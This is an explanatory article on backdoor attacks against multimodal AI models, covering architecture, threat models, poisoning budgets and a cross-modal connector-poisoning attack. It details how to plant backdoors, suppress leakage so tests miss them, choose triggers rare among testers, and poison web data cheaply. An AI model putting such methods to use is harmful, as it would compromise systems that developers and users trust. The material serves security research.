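# Backdoors in multimodal models: threat models and what attackers can use them for

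## Multimodal models, their parts, and what a backdoor is

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound and text. Some multimodal models answer typed questions about photographs, and others with similar designs search picture collections, move robot arms and operate computers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. It appears only when a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, is present, and otherwise the model works as its users expect.

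The threat arises largely because developers rarely train every part of these systems from scratch. They download parts and data that strangers have published, and if an attacker has altered one of them, the developer's product contains a poisoned component. The attacker objective is whatever the attacker wants the system to do once the trigger is present. In most published experiments, the objective is only to make the model print one fixed phrase. Most of these experiments also use open models released between 2022 and 2025 with about 7 billion parameters or fewer (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts), so their figures don't describe the much larger models that leading companies now sell.

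### From a photograph to an answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, follow a photograph of cats and the question "What are those?" through a typical model, which answers "two cats". Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the same path in one line:

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

Here x is the photograph, q the question and y the answer. The formula reads from the inside out.

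The encoder, E, turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, each representing one small region of the image and some of its surroundings. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many backdoor experiments use, the encoder takes images 336 pixels square and produces lists of 1,024 numbers. This encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier system trained to match pictures with captions.

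The connector, C, converts the image encoder's output into the lists of 4,096 numbers that the language model in LLaVA-1.5 works with. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5, uses a two-layer neural network for this. The first layer has 1,024 × 4,096 weights and the second has 4,096 × 4,096, about 21 million in all, or roughly 0.3% of the size of the 7-billion-parameter language model.

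L, the language model, splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each. A patch of fur and the word "those" now have the same form, a list of 4,096 numbers. L receives the translated image regions and the question's tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

Some connectors are more elaborate. BLIP-2, another open model, uses a set of learned query vectors to select and compress the encoder's output, while Flamingo adds extra layers inside the language model. Other models have no separate connector. They convert every modality into a common set of tokens and process all of them with a single network. An attack that depends on swapping in a poisoned connector cannot be used against these models.

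The three-part design dates from the early 2020s, but people still use it at large scale. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, note that most current vision-language models train the encoder and language model together. They used the older method of freezing both and training only a connector between them. The connector had 50 million parameters, the encoder had 400 million, and the language model, GLM-5.2, had 743 billion and no vision of its own. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. It scored 42.3% without the images, so much of its score can come from educated guesses based on the text.

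Their analysis of the system's internals matters more for security. A simple linear classifier that read only the connector's output could tell the object in a picture from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03 to that score. In effect, the connector's output already contained the concept "dog". If that holds more widely, an attacker who controls the encoder or the connector can change the concepts the language model receives without modifying the language model itself.

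### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are useful because inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embedding vectors and ignores their lengths. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers instead of a thousand. The cat photograph has the embedding (1, 2, 2), the caption "two cats" has (2, 3, 6), and the caption "a red bus" has (6, −3, 2). The photograph's embedding has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and each caption's embedding has length 7.

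- Photograph and "two cats": (1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6) / (3×7) = 20/21, or about 0.95.
- Photograph and "a red bus": (1×6 − 2×3 + 2×2) / (3×7) = 4/21, or about 0.19.

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Doubling every number in a caption's embedding would leave both results unchanged. Many systems therefore scale all embeddings to length 1 in advance. The sum of products then equals the cosine, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out.

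CLIP learns its embeddings from batches of pictures and their captions. It computes the cosine between every picture and every caption in a batch, and training raises the value for each picture and its own caption and lowers the rest. Training does not check whether a caption describes its picture, so an attacker who can retrain an encoder can move a chosen picture's embedding close to that of any caption. An attacker who only controls the input can often alter a picture so that its embedding moves towards a chosen point. In PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images, audio and text, Wang, Bai and colleagues measured average cosines between 0.19 and 0.54 from ordinary inputs to a point they had picked, and at least 0.95 after adjusting the inputs to approach it.

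### What makes it a backdoor

The idea is older than multimodal chat models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The finished network is highly accurate on the customer's held-out samples but misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen. The customer's tests miss this because they contain no such inputs.

A backdoored model must behave normally on clean inputs and do what the attacker wants on triggered ones. If it misbehaves on clean inputs too, somebody will notice. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of such attacks, adds under "trojan" that the trigger must be rare in normal use so that ordinary users don't keep setting it off.

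Training towards both requirements takes a loss, a number that training tries to make small, with two terms. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that sorts backdoors in vision-language models into five categories, gives the general form, which in simplified notation is:

loss(θ) = average over clean examples of ℓ(f(x, q), y) + λ × average over poisoned examples of ℓ(f(x′, q′), y′)

In this formula, f is the whole model and θ is whichever weights the attacker or victim is training. The penalty ℓ is large when the model gives the listed answer a low probability. In a clean example, y is the correct answer to question q about image x. In a poisoned example, the image, the question or both carry the trigger, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model useful, while the second trains it to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

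The two terms need not conflict if the model can tell triggered inputs from clean ones. Training then makes the trigger strongly influence the model's output. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that the trigger word in backdoored text classifiers drew attention weight (the share of influence that each word has on the others) away from words such as "brilliant" that should have determined the answer.

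The factor λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ freely and add further terms, but one who only slips examples into somebody else's dataset can do neither. In that second case, the victim trains on the pooled data and each example counts once. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, they carry about 1% of the weight, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.01. BackdoorVLM sets λ to 1 here. Taken literally, with clean and poisoned examples averaged separately, that would give the poisoned examples as much total weight as all the clean ones.

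The formula does not restrict y′. It can be the same sentence in every poisoned example, which gives a fixed target output, or it can vary between examples, as the correct response to some other instruction would. Experiments are needed to show how well a model learns this harder, varying mapping.

### Attacks that look similar

To make an adversarial input, the attacker searches for a small change δ to the image or sound that makes an unmodified model give a wrong or chosen answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the targeted version as finding the δ that minimises the loss ℓ(F(X + δ; θ), Y_target) while δ stays below a set size. The weights θ stay fixed during this search, whereas backdoor training optimises θ.

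Prompt injection also leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as text in a picture or a signal blended into a recording. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to combining untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. The model then follows the attacker's instructions because it was trained to follow instructions.

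Data poisoning without a trigger changes the model's weights, but the attack needs no special signal afterwards. In Shadowcast, an attack from 2024, researchers added ordinary-looking image-and-text pairs to a model's training data, and the trained model then misdescribed ordinary pictures. Papers do not always agree on which attacks count as backdoors. Jain and colleagues classify Shadowcast as data poisoning, while BackdoorVLM lists it among backdoor attacks.

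A rough test is to run the suspicious input through a clean copy of the same model. A prompt injection will usually work there too, and so will an adversarial input built against the clean weights. A backdoor trigger will have no effect. If the suspect model also misbehaves on ordinary inputs, untriggered poisoning is the likelier explanation.

Some attacks combine the two approaches. Wang, Yang and colleagues started with models that had a backdoor triggered by a particular word in the text. They then altered an image until its embeddings resembled that word's embedding. The image triggered the backdoor even though the text was clean and nobody had poisoned the vision encoder. The same kind of search produces adversarial inputs, but this attack relies on a response that only the backdoored model has, so it still counts as a backdoor attack. The connector attack by Wang, Bai and colleagues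 works similarly.

### Counting successes

Four numbers describe most experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker achieves their objective, as judged by the study's own test. Leakage is the share of untriggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Clean utility is how well the model does its normal job on clean inputs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so it can't be calculated from the test results.

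In a hypothetical experiment, an attacker alters 200 of 20,000 training examples, then tests the model on 1,000 inputs with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | attacker's output on 940 of 1,000 triggered inputs | 94.0% |
| Leakage | attacker's output on 2 of 1,000 clean inputs | 0.2% |
| Clean utility | 755 of 1,000 clean inputs answered correctly, against 770 for a clean model | 75.5%, a loss of 1.5 points |
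| Poisoning rate | 200 of 20,000 training examples | 1.0% |

Even a leakage of 0.2% can matter if the trigger is rare. If one real input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the hidden behaviour will appear by accident about 20 times for every time the attacker calls it up, which makes the backdoor harder to keep secret. A test that finds no leakage in 1,000 inputs, and so reports 0.0%, is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

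A backdoor's effect on utility is clearer when the poisoned model is compared with one given the same extra training without the poison. BackdoorVLM instead compares its poisoned models with the originals before any extra training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, the captioning score rises from 37.6 to around 138 because the extra training taught it the caption style that the metric rewards. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, another open model, accuracy on questions about images falls from 76.7 to about 75.2, and the extra training may account for some or all of this small loss.

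ASR also depends on the scoring rule. Wang, Yang and colleagues exclude empty answers and answers containing a non-English sentence. This is defensible, but it can raise the reported ASR. If a study excluded 100 of 1,000 triggered answers and 810 of the remaining 900 succeeded, it would report 90% instead of the 81% it would get by counting all 1,000.

A fixed phrase, such as the "This is a backdoor" used by Wang, Bai and colleagues, avoids most of these difficulties. A program can search each answer for the phrase without a human or AI judge. A clean model would almost never write those words about a photograph of cats, so the rate without an attack is practically zero. By contrast, when the objective was lifting safety rules, BackdoorVLM's unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B already met the test on 35.6% of requests without a trigger. The matching rule can still affect the result for a fixed phrase.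 In one setting Wang, Bai and colleagues tested on the open model ChatBridge, the ASR was 89.0% when they required the whole phrase and 99.0% when the word "backdoor" was enough.

The fixed phrase also makes training easier, because every poisoned example has the same answer and the second term of the loss trains the model to produce only that answer. This makes it a reasonable choice for researchers who mainly want to know whether a new trigger or poisoned part works at all. But a 99% success rate on a fixed phrase shows only that the trigger reliably produces that one output. It doesn't show whether the same poisoned part could produce answers that change with the user's image and question, which carrying out an attacker's instruction would require.

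## What an attacker can poison and what the attacker must know

The damage a backdoor can do depends on its circumstances as well as its output. A threat model describes an attacker's access, knowledge and aims. For a multimodal backdoor, it must specify where the attacker gets in, what they know about the rest of the system, who presents the trigger and who suffers the harm. Researchers tend to concentrate on the first two, but the last two determine whether the backdoor affects anyone except the attacker.

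### Where the attacker gets in

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is often to poison the training data. Developers collect pictures and captions from the web in quantities that nobody can fully check. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on CLIP-style encoders, treats poisoning this data as the more realistic of two routes. Fine-tuning data, the smaller sets used to adapt a trained model to a task, has a similar weakness. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors and connectors, notes that developers often get this data by crawling the web or paying outsiders to label examples.

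The second route in *BadCLIP++* is to publish a poisoned model. An attacker can also publish a poisoned encoder, connector or retriever on its own. Jain and colleagues explain that poisoning an encoder is appealing because many models reuse the same one, so a single upload can carry the backdoor into all of them. An attacker may also be able to add entries to the knowledge base that a retriever searches, which requires no training.

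*BackdoorVLM* distinguishes data-level access, which lets an attacker supply training examples, from training-level access, which gives the attacker control of the training itself. Six of the ten published attacks it tabulates need only data-level access. A data-level attacker doesn't choose which weights change, because the victim decides which parts of the model to fine-tune. In three of those six attacks, the victim trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model. In the other three, the victim trained both the connector and the language model.

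An attacker who controls training can change the loss function. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has a trained model but not its training data. The attacker uses 3,000 public examples and a copy of each with the trigger added, and wants the model to insert a fixed phrase into otherwise accurate captions. After ordinary training, the model inserted the phrase into 99.9% of captions for triggered images, but also into 62.7% of captions for clean ones, which any user would notice.

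To stop the leakage, they added a penalty for departing from the original model on clean inputs:

KL(F(x, q) ‖ F̃(x, q))

Here F is the original model, F̃ is the backdoored one, and KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are. Used alone, this penalty removed both the leakage and the backdoor, so the ASR fell to zero. The full method also keeps triggered captions close to their intended wording and adjusts the weight of clean and poisoned examples during training. It reduced leakage to 0.0% and kept the ASR at 99.9%.

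A data-level attacker can't add these terms but may not need them, since text triggers rarely leaked in *BackdoorVLM*'s tests at about 1% poisoning.

### What the attacker knows

Jain and colleagues use the three standard levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, a grey-box attacker knows some parts of the model, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

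People who poison web data usually know very little about the eventual victim. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its training recipe, or the format in which users' requests will reach it. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) also assumes that the attacker cannot control what others build on the poisoned encoder.

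Activating a backdoor can take more knowledge than planting one. Wang, Yang and colleagues activated a text backdoor through an altered image. Their attacker needed the model's weights, the original text trigger and the output it produced, but had no part in planting the backdoor. One person could therefore plant a backdoor and another exploit it. The weights of an open model are public, so the trigger is the only secret the second person would have to learn.

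### Who presents the trigger and who suffers the harm

In the usual experiment, described in *ProjLens*, the attacker submits the triggered image. If they do this in a private chat and the model prints a fixed phrase, nobody else sees it. The output can harm others only if it reaches them. For example, if an online shop uses a model to caption sellers' photographs, a dishonest seller can upload a triggered photograph, and buyers will read the caption. A backdoor that lifts the model's safety rules is a partial exception, because the attacker wants the output for themselves and does the harm later by using it.

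If the trigger is a physical object, the attacker does not need to submit any input to the model. *BackdoorVLM* lists BadVLMDriver, a research attack of this kind on driving models. The attacker only has to put the object where a vehicle's camera will see it, and the people in and around the vehicle bear the risk.

The user can also supply the trigger without knowing it. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses ordinary words as triggers, so the backdoor activates whenever somebody types one. Jain and colleagues describe a related attack with no added trigger, where the behaviour appears when the model discusses a particular object.

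Hu and colleagues compared a naturally occurring trigger with a planted one, though only in text models. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The attack counted as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. Against the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that appeared in the user's request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker had to plant in material the agent would read.

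The triggers differed in type as well as source, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the source alone. Still, the result undermines the assumption that an attacker must be present to activate a backdoor.

Testers may also use natural triggers, which could expose the backdoor, so the best triggers for an attacker are common among the intended victims and rare elsewhere. The file paths in this experiment contained a particular company's name, which would make them common on that company's machines and unusual on other people's.

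### An objective as a condition and a behaviour

An attacker objective can be written as a pair (c, g). The condition c says when the hidden behaviour appears, and g says what the model then does:

F̃(x, q, s) = g(x, q, s) if c(x, q, s) is true, and F(x, q, s) otherwise

As before, x is the image and q is the instruction. The situation s covers everything else that might matter, such as the task, the earlier conversation or the time of day. The third question of the threat model is then who can make the condition c true, and the fourth is whom the result of g reaches.

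Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian crossing with a red light and, on a nearby lamp post, a sticker that is the backdoor's trigger. When the user asks "Can I cross now?", a clean model answers "No, the light is red."

| Objective | Condition c | Behaviour g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target output | Sticker visible | A constant: the same text t every time | "The road is closed." |
| Instruction redirection | Sticker visible | F(x, q*, s), the answer to the attacker's question q* | The model reads out the van's number plate, because q* is "What number plates can you see?" |
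| Retrieval manipulation | Sticker visible | A changed ranking of stored items | An advertisement ranks above the page on crossing rules |
| Multi-target backdoor | Blue sticker (c₁) or yellow sticker (c₂) | g₁ for blue, g₂ for yellow | Blue gives "The road is closed"; yellow gives the number plate |
| Conditional trigger | Sticker visible and the question is about crossing | Any of the above | "Can I cross now?" gets the attacker's answer; "What colour is the van?" gets a normal one |

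Redirection would have to produce a different number plate for a photograph of another street, so the model must still understand the picture while ignoring what the user asked. With a multi-target backdoor, the model must also distinguish c₁ from c₂.

A conditional trigger leaves g unchanged but makes c harder to meet by accident. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows the sticker and one question in 20 is about crossing. If the two are independent, they occur together in one input in 200,000. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of setting off the sticker-only trigger at least once, but only about a 5% chance if the trigger also requires a question about crossing.

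### How much poison an attack needs

Carlini and Terzis were the first to measure poisoning attacks on models that learn from image-caption pairs. They trained CLIP-style models on 3 million pairs from the web. In 300 of these pairs (0.01%), the image had a small patch and the caption matched the attacker's chosen label. The trained models gave that label to images with the patch about half the time. Earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers had needed to poison around 1% of the data, which would mean altering about a million images in CLIP's training set.

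They also varied the amount of clean data. For these comparisons they measured how closely the embeddings of triggered images clustered, because measuring success rates directly would have meant training far more models. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack was about as strong in a dataset of 50,000 pairs as in one of 3 million. With 75, it weakened only when the dataset exceeded a million pairs. These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

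Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in much larger text models. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its safety rules when a trigger appeared, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

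The 250-document result doesn't establish a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and the models trained from scratch never went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues included that later training. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the planted trigger. Their objective and training both differed from those of Souly and colleagues, so it's unclear which explains the weaker result.

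The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the poisoning's effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million.

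The evidence is less complete for multimodal models that write text. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, to mention a banana whenever the trigger was present. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for four of their six triggers on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

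| Trigger | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image blended over the whole picture | 44.9 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Small patch | 0.7 | 24.1 | 75.2 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.7 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 90.5 | 98.2 |
| Slight warping | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70.2 | 83.3 |

The repeated 0.7% probably comes from real bananas in the test photographs. On Flickr30K, another photograph collection, these three weaker triggers all scored 0.0% at the lowest poisoning rate.

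The trigger, and the model or its training set, can therefore matter as much as the amount of poison. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three image triggers, including the blended one, failed completely on LLaVA-7B when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

The version of *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* that Liang, Liang and colleagues presented in 2025 used a larger fine-tuning set of 350,000 examples. Attack success rates reached 97% with 700 examples poisoned, or 0.2% of the set. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters most, but the larger set also contained different data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that number.

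Extra poison may add almost nothing beyond a certain point. *Phantasia* (2026), an attack that makes the model answer the attacker's question about the image, achieved an ASR of 73.07% on visual questions with 1,000 poisoned examples and 73.27% with 3,000. On captioning, the same increase raised the ASR only from 20.42% to 20.51%. Since tripling the poison barely helped, the difficulty presumably lies in the behaviour itself. None of these experiments on multimodal models that write text repeated the key test by Souly and colleagues, which held the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data.

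### When the attacker's data look different

Someone who poisons a dataset rarely knows what images the finished model will see. Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this problem, known as domain shift, by redrawing the training images with an image generator in an Expressionist or Realist style. They poisoned 5% of the redrawn set, fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on it and tested the model on ordinary photographs.

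The small patch succeeded on 99.5% of photographs without the shift, but on only 7.7% after Expressionist training and 14.3% after Realist training. The blended image's success rate barely changed, at 99.2% and 98.4%. The low-frequency pattern fell from 90.5% to 51.5% in one style and 1.0% in the other, and warping failed in both. Clean captions got only slightly worse, so a change of style can disable a backdoor without doing much harm to the model's normal captioning.

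Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and don't depend on the details of particular images or models. They also argue that the trigger and the rest of the picture both influence the answer, and that the rest of the picture outweighed the patch when the style changed. A redesigned patch kept about 80% of its original success rate on OpenFlamingo and on Otter, a related model, but less than 30% on BLIP-2. They suggest that the attack works less well on BLIP-2 because fine-tuning changes fewer of its parameters.

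Turning every training image into a painting is an extreme test, though. The ordinary patch still worked well when up to 90% of the training images were redrawn and the rest were original. Rewording the training answers generally raised success rates. An attacker with a rough idea of the victim's images may therefore do almost as well as one who knows them exactly, but a success rate measured on matching data is still optimistic for an attacker who has to guess.

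### Poisoning outside research

No study cited here documents a multimodal backdoor that an attacker planted in a system outside research. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a successful backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests and the survey by Jain and colleagues covers peer-reviewed research, not incidents.

People do poison training data in practice. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on their websites. Two trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and the third, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and one in FineWeb, a filtered training set. Filtering offered little protection against the faulty code, since 93.6% of it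 passed a public filter, compared with 95.0% of real code.

Attackers can poison images too. Nightshade alters pictures so that they mislead image generators trained on them, and users downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. Such tools aim to degrade models or deter data collection. They show that strangers can get altered material into the supply chain, although they don't plant a secret trigger for later use.

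Planting enough examples for a backdoor also looks affordable. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image-text collection, by buying about $60 worth of expired web domains. That is roughly 40,000 pairs, over a hundred times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used.

For text, Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that a given page carries a poisoned comment into the training set. An attacker would therefore have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in, which automated posting makes feasible.

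## A poisoned connector that any kind of input can activate

A connector is small enough to train with little compute, which makes it an attractive part to poison. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested connector poisoning on models that accept several modalities. Their attacker trains the backdoor on one modality, such as images, and later activates it through another, such as audio, which they call cross-modal activation. This would help an attacker if, for example, the finished service accepted audio but not images.

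The attacker publishes a connector made for a particular encoder and language model. The developer gets those two parts from their official sources and leaves them unchanged. Since all three parts are public, the attacker can assemble the same system and use it to prepare inputs without querying the developer's version.

### How the attack works

The first phase ties a small region of the embedding space to a target response. The attacker takes one seed example, say a photograph, and makes 49 variants of it by cropping, flipping, blurring and similar changes. All 50 get the same answer, "This is a backdoor". Another 450 clean examples keep their ordinary captions, so the poisoning rate is 10%. Training changes only the connector, and it minimises a loss with three terms:

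loss = L_CE + λ₁ L_feat + λ₂ L_drift

- L_CE is low when the language model gives the listed answer a high probability. It rewards the connector for drawing the phrase from the 50 poisoned examples and the right captions from the clean ones.
- L_feat is the average of ‖C̃(E(x)) − C(E(x))‖² over clean examples, where C is the original connector and C̃ the poisoned one. It rewards the poisoned connector for giving clean inputs the same embeddings as before. The penalty that Lyu and colleagues used against leakage has the same purpose, but it compares the whole model's output probabilities.
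- L_drift is the squared difference between the old and new weights, and it rewards small changes to the connector.

In the second phase, the attacker finds the centre of the region. The connector now produces similar embeddings for the 50 poisoned examples, and the attacker averages these embeddings. Averaging vectors that point in slightly different directions gives a shorter vector, so the attacker scales the result back up to the embeddings' average length. For instance, (0, 5) and (4.8, 1.4) both have length 5, but their average, (2.4, 3.2), has length 4. Scaling it to length 5 gives (3, 4).

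In the third phase, the attacker takes an ordinary input of any modality and searches for a small change that moves its embedding z towards the centre m. The search minimises:

−α cos(z, m) + β ‖z − m‖²

The first term rewards pointing in the same direction as m, and the second rewards being close to it. After each step, the search limits the change to a fixed maximum size. The attacker then submits the altered input with the question used in the poisoned training examples. Wang, Bai and colleagues report no results for other questions, so it's unclear whether the backdoor would work if someone other than the attacker wrote the question.

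Earlier work did something similar to this last phase on clean models. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes altering an input in one modality until its embedding matches that of an unrelated input in another. These alterations misled systems built on several encoders, including ImageBind, which two of the three models in the connector experiments use. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues reduced the success of such attacks on ImageBind to nearly zero by first passing inputs through a generative model.

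### Success rates

PandaGPT, the main test model, follows instructions about sounds even though its developers trained the connector on 160,000 image-and-language examples (*PandaGPT*, 2023). It can do so because ImageBind gives related sounds and pictures similar embeddings, which is the property the attack exploits. NExT-GPT has a similar design but a differently fine-tuned language model. ChatBridge is less similar because it has separate encoders for vision and audio, and its connector uses a different set of learned query vectors for each modality (*ChatBridge*, 2023).

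The table gives the share of altered inputs for which each model wrote the complete phrase. ChatBridge sends text straight to the language model, so the attack doesn't apply to its text inputs.

| Model | Modality used for poisoning | Images | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Images | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
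| NExT-GPT | Images | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Images | 100.0% | 61.0% | – |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0% | 100.0% | – |

Activation through the poisoned modality succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. Ten of the 14 cross-modal combinations reached 95% or more, and the lowest reached 61%. ChatBridge did worst even though its searches ran for 12,000 steps instead of 500. This is probably because its separate query vectors keep the modalities further apart.

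These are the best results across the permitted sizes of change, and the largest size usually worked best. For images, the largest size let every colour value change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8, none of the five cross-modal combinations that used images succeeded more than 33% of the time, and images activated the audio-poisoned PandaGPT connector only 1.5% of the time. At the smallest size for audio, cross-modal activation never worked. Activation within a single modality needed smaller changes. With the limit of 8, images still activated PandaGPT's image-poisoned connector 92.5% of the time.

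The text column needs even more caution, because Wang, Bai and colleagues altered the text's embeddings and did not look for words that would produce them. Words are discrete, so there may be no sentence with the required embeddings. They describe this condition as a diagnostic, and it doesn't show that anyone could type a message that activates the backdoor. For audio, they altered a recording's features and not its waveform, so those results don't show that a playable sound would work either.

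All three poisoned PandaGPT connectors had 0.0% leakage on clean inputs of the modality used for poisoning. Captioning scores hardly changed, but some were too low to fall much. The image-poisoned connector scored 0.07 and the audio-poisoned one 0.009 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions in runs of four words and has a maximum of 1.

A backdoor can also affect clean inputs when leakage is zero. *ProjLens* describes a backdoor in the connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B that makes the model refuse to answer. On clean images, the model rarely or never refused, but a normalised measure of the refusal's probability rose from 13.3% to 50.9%. The baseline is the model before fine-tuning, so ordinary training may explain part of the rise. The result still suggests that a backdoor can make its target response more likely on all inputs without causing leakage that counting outputs would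 detect.

### How much the backdoor adds

An attacker who can search for altered inputs may not need a backdoor. Wang, Bai and colleagues also searched for the same phrase against PandaGPT with a clean connector, which allows a direct comparison with the poisoned one.

| Altered input | Clean connector | Image-poisoned connector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 81.5% | 99.5% | 18.0 points |
| Audio | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
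| Text embeddings | 99.2% | 99.4% | 0.2 points |

The backdoor raises the attack success rate (ASR) by a large amount only for images, the modality used to plant it. With other modalities, it adds less than one percentage point, although the paper's main claim is that the backdoor works across modalities. The audio-poisoned connector had a lower ASR with images (74.5%) than the clean one (81.5%).

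The result with the clean connector is less surprising because the language model is clean in both cases. The attack can work only if some embeddings make an ordinary language model write "This is a backdoor". Poisoning the connector makes those embeddings easier to reach, but an extensive search can often reach them without poisoning.

The poisoned connector may still have a practical advantage. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that their attacker works offline, while the search against a clean system assumes repeated feedback from that system. But an attacker could also download a clean public connector and search offline in the same way. Supplying the connector guarantees that the attacker knows it, which is an advantage only if the developer would otherwise have used a private one.

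The search may also need less computation, because moving an embedding towards a known point only requires calculations through the encoder and connector. The language model, which is usually much larger than both, can be skipped. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't compare the computation needed, but a similar shortcut in the infection attack described below cut the operations per step from 233 trillion to 11 trillion on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B).

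They also trained five established kinds of image backdoor into the same connector, with the same data and computing budget, but these reached only 39.0% to 70.8%. The comparison probably understates what such backdoors can do, since *ProjLens* reports 98.3% for a simple colour patch that made LLaVA-1.5-7B add a fixed sentence to its captions, also with only the connector trained.

### Activating a text backdoor through an image

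The infection attack by Wang, Yang and colleagues also crosses modalities, but there the poison is in the language model, and an altered image activates a text backdoor. Their argument starts from the single sequence that combines image and word embeddings. In most current designs, the same attention layers process the whole sequence, with nothing that treats image embeddings as a separate kind. Suppose the trigger word has the embedding τ. If the backdoor responds to τ wherever it appears in the sequence, it should also respond when τ comes from the image. The attacker therefore needs a change δ to the image x such that, for some region i:

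C(E(x + δ))ᵢ = τ

The proof that such an image would work as well as the original trigger assumes two things. One is that position and modality don't matter to the backdoor, which is the hypothesis being tested. The other is that the encoder and connector are invertible, so that some image produces exactly τ. Real encoders have no usable inverse, so in practice the attacker searches for an image whose embeddings are close to τ.

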